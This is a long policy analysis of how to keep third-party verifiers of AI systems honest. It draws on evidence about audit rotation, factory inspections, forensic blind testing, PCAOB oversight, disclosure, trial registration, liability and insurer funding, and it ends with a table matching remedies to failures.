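Italy passed a law on audit firm rotation in 1975, and it took effect for all listed companies in the mid-1980s. Under the original rule, a company appointed an audit firm for three years and could reappoint it twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta used this rule in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2013) to test whether auditors behave differently when they cannot be reappointed. They looked for unusual short-term accruals (adjustable accounting estimates) in accounts from 1985 to 2004. In the third term, auditors were more conservative than in the first two, and companies recognised losses sooner.

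Cameran, Francis and colleagues viewed the same rule much less favourably in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*. New audit firms charged 16% less than normal in the first year while working 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. They later charged more than normal, and the extra exceeded the discount. The quality of audited profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

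Both teams found better auditing late in an auditor's tenure. The limit may cause this improvement, because auditors in their last term can't be reappointed. But auditors may also improve because they have got to know the company, and in that case the limit means losing their knowledge every nine years. Most of the learning should happen early, so the extra strictness in the third term is some evidence for the first explanation. A conservative auditor isn't necessarily accurate, though, since a company can also mislead investors by understating its profits.

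Disciplinary records are consistent with the concern about new auditors. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite a finding that 58% of the regulator's suspensions of Italian audit partners involved auditors in their first three years with a client. If suspensions were spread evenly over nine years, the share would be about a third. The new auditors may have been too keen to keep the client, or they may not have known where to look.

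### A new partner or a new firm

In 2006 Italy added a six-year limit for partners, so researchers could compare partner rotation with firm rotation in one country. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) does this for 2006 to 2012. After a change of partner, its measures of suspicious earnings were 26% to 36% lower. A change of firm brought no further improvement. Investors also seemed to trust reported profits more after a change of partner and less after a change of firm, though this difference disappeared when the researchers compared only the year of the change with the year before.

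Horton and colleagues point out that partner rotation might work only because firms must also rotate. A partner who knows that another firm will eventually inspect the files has a reason to correct old mistakes, but one who expects a colleague to take over may not. Italy never had partner rotation alone, so the researchers couldn't test this explanation, and their results only tentatively support rotating partners while keeping the same firm.

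The US has for decades required audit partners to rotate, but not audit firms, and the limit for a partner is now five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the US audit regulator on 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. Their measures of audit quality included accruals, corrections to published accounts, and faults that inspectors found in audits. On average, quality didn't fall as a partner approached the five-year limit, and there was little sign that a new partner noticed what the old one had missed. However, companies announced more corrections in the two years after a change.

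A small sample probably doesn't explain the absence of an effect, because Gipper and colleagues could have detected a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets. The result is consistent with the idea that partner rotation works only when combined with firm rotation, but stricter enforcement in the US than in Italy could also keep partners careful for all five years. Since the limit applied to everyone, the data can't show what partners would do after 15 years with one client.

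Audit firms also try to make these changes go smoothly. For large clients, the next partner often shadows the current one before taking over, which preserves knowledge but may pass on the same assumptions. There was no such handover in the 431 cases where a US company changed audit firms, and inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's first audit. Companies that change firms voluntarily may already be in trouble, so the new firm's lack of knowledge about the company might explain only part of this.

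Mismatched limits for firms and partners can leave one partner with a short term. Italy now allows a firm nine years and a partner seven, so a partner who serves the full seven leaves two for a successor. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality under the partner with the shorter term, who has less reason to spend time learning about the client. Regulators could reduce this problem by choosing limits that divide evenly, such as five years for a partner and ten for a firm.

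### The European rule since 2016

Since 2016 the European Union has required banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years. Countries may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit jointly. Partners must leave the audit after seven years.

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined whether new auditors focus on different matters from their predecessors. Auditors in Europe must list the matters that most needed their attention, such as the value of an acquired business. Federsel compared each list with the previous year's, using 6,103 annual audits from 29 countries between 2018 and 2022.

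| | Same firm and partner | New partner | New firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters listed | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| Share that were new | 19% | 22% | 37% |
| Matters dropped since last year | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.12 |

A new firm changed the list of matters far more than a new partner did, and the pattern held after Federsel allowed for differences between companies. He interprets this as a fresh look, but it could also be a loss of knowledge, because new firms dropped nearly twice as many matters as auditors who stayed, and the lists don't show whether the dropped matters still deserved attention. About 72% of the changes of firm were from one of the four largest audit firms to another, which gave many companies a new auditor with similar methods.

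The EU also hoped that rotation would give smaller firms a chance. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* found little or no reduction in the largest firms' dominance.

Company accounts showed fewer suspicious accruals after the EU audit reform, according to EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver*, a summary of a 2026 study by Mnif and Bouassida. But the reform also restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients and gave companies' audit committees more power. The study also found that longer relationships between auditors and clients were associated with better audits, which makes it harder to credit rotation for the improvement.

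Unlike Duflo and colleagues, who sent engineers to measure pollution in Gujarat, none of these researchers could check the audits against the truth. Accruals can be unusual for honest reasons, such as a bad year for sales. This may partly explain why studies of rotation disagree so often.

### Inspectors who return to the same factory

Clothing and electronics brands pay to have their suppliers' factories inspected for problems such as locked fire exits, child labour or unpaid wages. These inspections are more like checking AI work than company audits are, because the inspector goes through a list of yes-or-no questions in a short visit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large inspection company between 2004 and 2009.

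Inspections found 6.5 violations on average. Teams that included someone who had inspected the factory before reported 4% fewer, or about 0.3. Teams paid by the supplier or its agent instead of the brand reported 8% fewer, or about 0.6. Each additional course the best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more violations, or about one more for every seven courses. More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each additional year added less. All-male teams reported fewer than other teams.

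Factories tend to fix problems between visits, so a returning inspector may find fewer violations because the factory has improved. The second inspection of a factory found nearly one violation fewer than the first. Short and colleagues therefore compared inspections of the same factory and adjusted for how many it had already had. The inspection company assigned people mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that returning inspectors were sent to better factories.

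Nobody inspected the factories again, so the missing violations might include trivial ones that a returning inspector sensibly ignored. But if the results are right, a brand would gain more by paying for the inspection directly or insisting on well-trained inspectors than by asking for a different inspector. Sending the same inspector back could also make a visit quicker and cheaper, according to managers at several inspection companies.

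### Time limits for auditors of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already limits how long an auditor can keep examining the same software company. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow the act. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, bars an auditing organisation from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row and from charging a fee that depends on the result. In the 12 months before and after an audit, the organisation also can't sell the platform other services related to the matters audited.

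Because the audits are yearly, the limit on side services forces a firm to choose between auditing a platform and advising it on the same subject, but it doesn't restrict unrelated work. A firm that earned $1 million from auditing a platform and $20 million from giving it tax advice could keep doing both, and would have good reason to avoid displeasing the platform.

The ten-year limit hasn't forced any auditor out yet. Platforms published their second round of audits in late 2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, so an auditor hired for the first round can stay into the 2030s. Until then, the limit mainly affects what auditors expect, and an auditor who could collect fees for eight more years still has a lot to lose.

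### Who picks the next verifier

A shorter limit would leave less money at stake with each client, but more clients would be looking for a new auditor each year. Suppose an auditor of AI agents has 30 clients. Under a ten-year limit, it must replace about three of them each year. Under a three-year limit, it must replace about ten. If vendors prefer lenient auditors, a reputation for leniency becomes more valuable as the limit gets shorter, because the auditor has to attract new clients more often.

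Gujarat's three-year limit is a discouraging precedent, since auditors still invented readings when plants chose and paid them.

Compulsory rotation can also hide suspicious changes of auditor. Customers may ask why a vendor fired its auditor after a critical report, but if every vendor changes auditors every three years, a vendor can wait for a strict auditor's term to end and then choose a lenient one without attracting attention. Assigning the successor by lot would prevent this. Publishing the names of the old and new auditors, with the number of faults each found, would be a weaker measure that lets customers notice a sudden drop.

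### New reviewers, same vendor

A company that checks chatbot answers could rotate its reviewers every month at little cost. This might stop a reviewer from getting used to one client's style or becoming friendly with its staff, and it may bring a small improvement, judging by the factory inspections. But if the company gets half its income from the client, each new reviewer still works for a manager who doesn't want to lose the account.

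The same applies to credit rating agencies that rotate their analysts. In 2004, S&P staff discussed loosening their criteria for CDOs because the agency might lose deals. Whichever analyst rated the next CDO would have used the looser criteria. A new analyst can drop a predecessor's habits but must still follow the agency's rules, and the agency still needs fees.

### Terms in years, models in months

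An assessor who tests an AI agent every quarter, as AIUC does, completes ten assessments in two and a half years, while an annual company auditor takes ten years to complete ten audits. If familiarity grows with each contact, a time limit borrowed from company audits would be far too long for AI assessors. A limit on the number of assessments might make more sense, though the assessor's staff may also get to know the vendor's staff between tests.

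Changing assessors should take less extra work when developers release new models often. In the earlier example, an IVO needed 200 hours to learn how a developer's systems worked. If 120 of those hours concern a model that the developer will replace before the next assessment, the old IVO would have to spend 120 hours on the replacement anyway, so hiring a new one adds only 80. The old IVO's remaining advantage is its knowledge of the company, such as where it keeps its logs and which engineers answer questions candidly.

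If new assessors miss more in their first months, a developer shouldn't bring one in just before releasing its most capable model. The new assessor could start with a smaller update. The EU requires a departing audit firm to give its successor access to all relevant information, and AI assessors could do the same. However, the successor would learn more about the old assessor's blind spots by running some tests before reading the files.

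Rotation can also become predictable when few assessors are qualified. The EU makes an audit firm wait four years before it can return to a client. If AI assessors served three-year terms with the same waiting period and only three were qualified, the developer could choose between two candidates at the first change but would have only one at every later change. After the first change, it couldn't shop for a lenient successor. But each assessor would know years in advance who would review its work and whose work it would review, and the three might find it convenient not to criticise one another.

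## Tests of re-checking, disclosure and liability

Rotation brings in a new verifier but doesn't show whether the new one reads the files more carefully than the old one did. A client can test this without changing who pays, by giving the verifier some work with faults the client already knows about.

### Planted errors

In the earlier example, a reviewer saved $38 by glancing at a document instead of reading it. Only 10% of missed faults came to light, so careful reading paid only if the penalty for a discovered miss was above $7,600. Suppose the client now plants a known fault in 5% of the documents and notices every one the reviewer misses. Careful reading then pays when

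$$(0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.10) \times P > 38, \quad \text{that is, when } P > 691.$$

The first 0.05 is the chance of a planted fault, and the product after it is the chance of a real fault that somebody later discovers. If the AI system improves until only 1% of documents have real faults, the penalty has to rise to about $745, which most freelancers could afford. Without planted faults, it would have to rise to $38,000.

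Planting faults means the client pays for some reviews it doesn't need. If ten of every 200 documents contain a planted fault and each review costs $60, this adds about $3 to the cost of each real document, plus the cost of making the faults. Even careful reviewers will miss some planted faults, so fining them for each miss would be harsh. The client could instead judge them over all 200 documents. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults will find at least five of the ten more than 99% of the time, while a reviewer who never reads the documents will find none.

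Planting faults to test a reviewer works only if whoever plants them wants to know whether the reviewer will catch them. A vendor paying for a clean result has no reason to run this test. The vendor's customer does, and so does a review firm that wants to protect its reputation.

### How verifiers recognise a test

Crime laboratories have tried for years to hide tests in ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does it. Packaging, paperwork and case numbers often reveal that a case is a test, so staff from a separate quality division first studied what real cases looked like. They then took suspects' names from a fake-name website, picked Houston addresses from online maps and obtained case numbers from the police system. They bought blood with a known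 alcohol level and fired bullets from the laboratory's own guns. Because analysts could see who had requested each analysis, a real police officer had to send some of the requests.

From 2015 to 2018 the division submitted 973 samples. The laboratory completed 901 of them, and analysts recognised 51, about one in twenty, as tests. The count might not include cases where an analyst suspected a test and said nothing.

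Disguising tests seems worth the effort, because people do better when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which American laboratories received both declared and disguised test samples. The laboratories made more errors on the disguised ones, missing true matches and reporting false ones. Laboratory equipment has improved a lot since 1977.

Declared tests create their own conflict of interest, because the laboratories that buy them want their staff to pass. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that error rates on one large seller's firearms tests are usually 1% or less. The seller's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

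In 2023 the same company issued a harder test. Examiners had to say which of four bullets came from a particular gun, but none of the bullets had. One bullet was so different that almost everyone ruled it out. For the other three, 19% of answers were false matches. Nearly half the answers were "inconclusive", and 37% of the rest were wrong. A client that plants errors also needs a rule for inconclusive answers, or a reviewer could avoid ever being wrong by marking every doubtful passage "please verify".

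This one unusual test suggests that the earlier scores of 99% were high in large part because the questions were easy. It can't show how often examiners make mistakes in real cases.

Errors planted in AI-written text can be just as easy to spot. If someone changes one figure in a report, the total may no longer add up. If every reviewer gets the same planted errors, they can warn one another. A client that plants only wrong numbers will also teach its reviewers to check the numbers and neglect other problems, such as missing information, which even AI reviewers find hard to notice. Real errors that customers or earlier reviewers found would work better, since they look like the mistakes AI systems make. The client also has to remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the document.

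Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases in the routine work of AI evaluators where feasible. This should be easy at a firm that reviews hundreds of chatbot answers a day, but it would be very hard in a months-long assessment of an advanced model, because nobody could create a fake AI company that would convince an evaluator such as METR.

### Second checks that repeat the first

A client can also recheck a sample of real work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The second checker shouldn't know what the first one concluded. Scurich and Albright argue that a checker who knows tends to confirm the first one's errors. They point to a 2024 case at Rhode Island's crime laboratory in which three examiners all reported a match between items from different types of gun. In some cases, managers at the Houston laboratory hide the first firearms examiner's notes and conclusion from the second.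 A company that rechecks AI reviews could do the same by sending the second reviewer the original text without the first reviewer's comments.

### Public inspection of auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals. US companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB inspects a selection of each audit firm's work and publishes a report on the firm. It does this every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the others. The most closely watched figure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong.

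Auditors seem to respond to criticism. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examined how often auditors reported serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The predicted chance that a firm would report such a weakness was 2.0% after a mild inspection report (the 10th percentile of deficiency rates) and 5.2% after a harsh one (the 90th percentile).

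DeFond and Lennox found that after harsh reports, auditors were more likely to give these warnings to companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. This suggests that the auditors hadn't just become more cautious to protect themselves. Fees also rose at the firms with yearly inspections, as we would expect if the auditors were doing more work.

Some foreign governments don't let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more control weaknesses. The two groups had not differed before inspections began.

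*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) reports that share prices responded almost 20% more strongly to a given surprise in profits under the new regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The paper's method can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the new auditing standards and penalties.

### A sudden improvement

Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that the four largest firms' recent deficiency rates look very good.

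| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its better inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) is sceptical. It argues that chance can't plausibly explain the fall in the deficiency rate from 20% to 8%, and that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the recent trend had continued. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's improvement but nothing similar this time.

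The article suggests that regulators may have softened the findings. An audit firm can object to a draft report, and the PCAOB's board can then change it. The firm can also ask the SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, to review the findings. All of this happens in private. The four reports had the same date in 2025, but their dates were spread over nine weeks in 2026, which might mean that some firms objected. The article describes this as speculation. A change in which audits inspectors picked could also have lowered the rate, because they choose most audits by risk and only some at random. A separate rate for the randomly chosen audits would help outsiders compare years.

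The PCAOB is weaker than it was. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that part. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million for 2026, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) shows that the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July, and only five in the rest of the year. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according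 to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, the new chairman says he wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits mainly to check whether it works. He argues that a handful of audits, chosen without statistical sampling, are weak evidence about a whole firm. That is a fair point, and he says inspectors will keep reviewing files. But a firm can improve its written procedures much more easily than its audits, and Gujarat's audit system worked poorly even though its written rules looked strict.

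Brundage and colleagues propose overseeing AI auditors with a body modelled on the PCAOB. Kalkar and colleagues add that such a body should examine randomly chosen assessments, high-stakes ones and those that prompt credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and one with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments for a time. Kalkar and colleagues also think it may be wise to protect the body from political change. The PCAOB's experience supports this, because the SEC can cut the PCAOB's spending and replace its board, even though compulsory fees free it from asking Congress for a yearly budget.

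### Telling people about a conflict

Disclosure also does not change who pays for verification. The term covers two different remedies. A verifier can disclose that it has a conflict of interest, or a vendor can disclose every check it has bought.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested disclosure of conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who could study it up close. Advisers who were paid more if the volunteer's guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid more if the guess was high suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did.

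Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the advisers' extra exaggeration. The advisers may have expected the discount and raised their figures to offset it, or felt that fair warning made exaggeration acceptable. An engineer who could lose a licence might behave better than an adviser in a coin-jar experiment. Still, a note on a certificate that the vendor paid for the check probably won't protect customers much.

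Disclosure may work better when verifiers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. An AI auditor that had to publish the share of its income from its largest client might therefore look for other clients. If it instead had to disclose that its clients pay it, it could do little to avoid that conflict, because every client pays it.

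### Recording a check before its result is known

Registration deals with verifier shopping. Before each check starts, the vendor or verifier would record the version of the AI system, the tests and the standard for a pass in a public register. The register would later show either the result or that the vendor had withdrawn.

To see how much a customer could learn from this, suppose 5% of AI agents have a serious fault. A careful verifier passes 20% of the faulty agents and 90% of the sound ones. The vendor keeps trying new verifiers without changing the agent, and the verifiers' errors are independent.

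| What the register shows | Chance that the agent is faulty |
|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 1.2% |
| Failed once, then passed | 9% |
| Failed twice, then passed | 43% |

The customer sees the same certificate in all three cases if there is no register. A register leaves the vendor with little to gain from a third attempt.

Clinical trials offer the best evidence on registration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials. Researchers had registered the main outcome in advance for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

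In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a benefit on another measure related to heart disease. Without registration, some of them might have presented that measure as the main result. But heart patients were also getting better routine care by then, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The comparison has no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall came from registration. It also concerns researchers' freedom to choose among their own results, so it is weaker evidence about what a paying company would hide. Oostrom's finding that the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after journals required registration is more relevant to that question.

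Registration doesn't guarantee publication. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 41% of the trials covered by a US reporting law had results posted on time, and 64% had results posted at all. Registration still let outsiders see which results were missing and ask about them.

An AI vendor could get around a register by paying for an informal "readiness test" first and registering only the checks it expects to pass. It could also make a small change to a failed agent and register it as a new product. Large customers could reject certificates from unregistered checks, as medical journals reject unregistered trials, and could ask vendors to list earlier versions of each product.

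### Making verifiers pay for mistakes

A person who relies on a bad certificate often has no contract with the verifier, which can make it hard to sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, a lender that had relied on a careless audit couldn't recover its money for negligence alone, because the borrower had hired the accountants. A law could give customers of AI systems a clearer right to sue, but experience with credit ratings suggests it should be written carefully.

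The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue and penalise rating agencies. It also exposed them to liability as experts if a bond's offering documents quoted their ratings with their consent. The agencies promptly refused consent. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some bonds backed by loans, so sales of those bonds were about to stop. Within days, the SEC said it wouldn't enforce the requirement. If a few verifiers control a certificate that a market needs, they can refuse to accept liability for it.

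Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied corporate bond ratings before and after the Act passed. Afterward, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that didn't default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, so investors seem to have learned less from them. The agencies had apparently become more cautious without becoming more accurate. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which Dimitrov and colleagues interpret as a sign that agencies with more reputation to protect were more cautious. That interpretation relies partly on the disputed research about Fitch's growth. The economy was also recovering from a crisis, and the law applied to every agency at once, so there were no unaffected agencies to help separate the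 law's effects from those of the recovery.

Liability can make a reviewer too cautious. Suppose she expects to pay $10,000 for passing a faulty document but loses only $100 in goodwill for rejecting a sound one. She will reject any document with more than about a 1% chance of a serious fault. If a wrongful rejection costs everyone involved a total of $1,000, she should reject only documents with more than about a 9% chance, so she rejects those between 1% and 9% unnecessarily.

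The auditors in DeFond and Lennox's study also gave more warnings under pressure, but they gave them to companies that deserved them. One likely reason is that PCAOB inspectors examine how the auditor reached an opinion, so giving more unfavourable opinions doesn't help an auditor pass an inspection. A liability law for AI verifiers could similarly protect those who can show they ran the tests they promised. That defence would encourage fake records, so it would work best with back-checks.

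### Insurers as payers

Liability also does little if the verifier can't pay damages, so a client might require a freelance reviewer to carry insurance. Her insurer would then have a reason to ask how she works, but she would lose less from her own mistakes.

Insurers could also pay for checks on AI vendors because, as AIUC's founders point out, a lax certificate costs the agent's insurer money. In the 1890s, fire insurers similarly funded Underwriters Laboratories' tests of electrical products, though the organization later came to depend on fees from manufacturers.

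An insurer benefits from an accurate assessment only to the extent that its policy covers the loss. Suppose a careful assessment costs $50,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2% to 1%, preventing $100,000 of expected harm. If the policy covers the whole loss, the insurer should be willing to pay for the assessment. But if the policy pays out at most $2 million, the assessment saves the insurer only $20,000, and the insurer may prefer to accept a $2,000 certificate and charge a slightly higher premium. An insurer that excludes AI harm from its policies has no reason to pay for any check. Brundage and colleagues want governments to respond quickly to insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require the AI companies they buy from to carry explicit cover.

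Insurers also compete for customers, so a vendor may choose the one that requires the least testing. A salesperson who earns commission on new policies may not object to the light testing. An insurer that also sells the certificate, as AIUC does, earns money from it immediately and may not have to pay claims for years.

### Which remedy for which failure

None of these remedies deals with all three failures, so a buyer has to decide which failure it is most worried about. The table includes the remedies that change who chooses or pays the verifier.

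| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | What can still go wrong | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Verifier shopping and much of fee dependence | The verifier skips the work | Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| Pooled payment | Fee dependence | The assessed party still picks a lenient verifier | Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| Rotation | Fee dependence and familiarity | The assessed party picks the successor | Mixed results from company audits |
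| Planted errors | Rubber-stamping | The verifier recognises the tests | Crime laboratories |
| Back-checks | Rubber-stamping and false reports | The second checker copies the first | Gujarat trial, as part of a package |
| Public inspection | Rubber-stamping | The inspector comes under pressure | Studies of the PCAOB |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Fee dependence, weakly | The verifier exaggerates more | Laboratory experiments |
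| Registration of checks | Verifier shopping | Informal tests stay off the register | Clinical trials, without a control group |
| Liability | Rubber-stamping and knowingly false passes | The verifier becomes too cautious or can't pay | Credit ratings after 2010 |
| Payment by an insurer | Fee dependence on the assessed party | The insurer prefers a cheap certificate | Little direct evidence |
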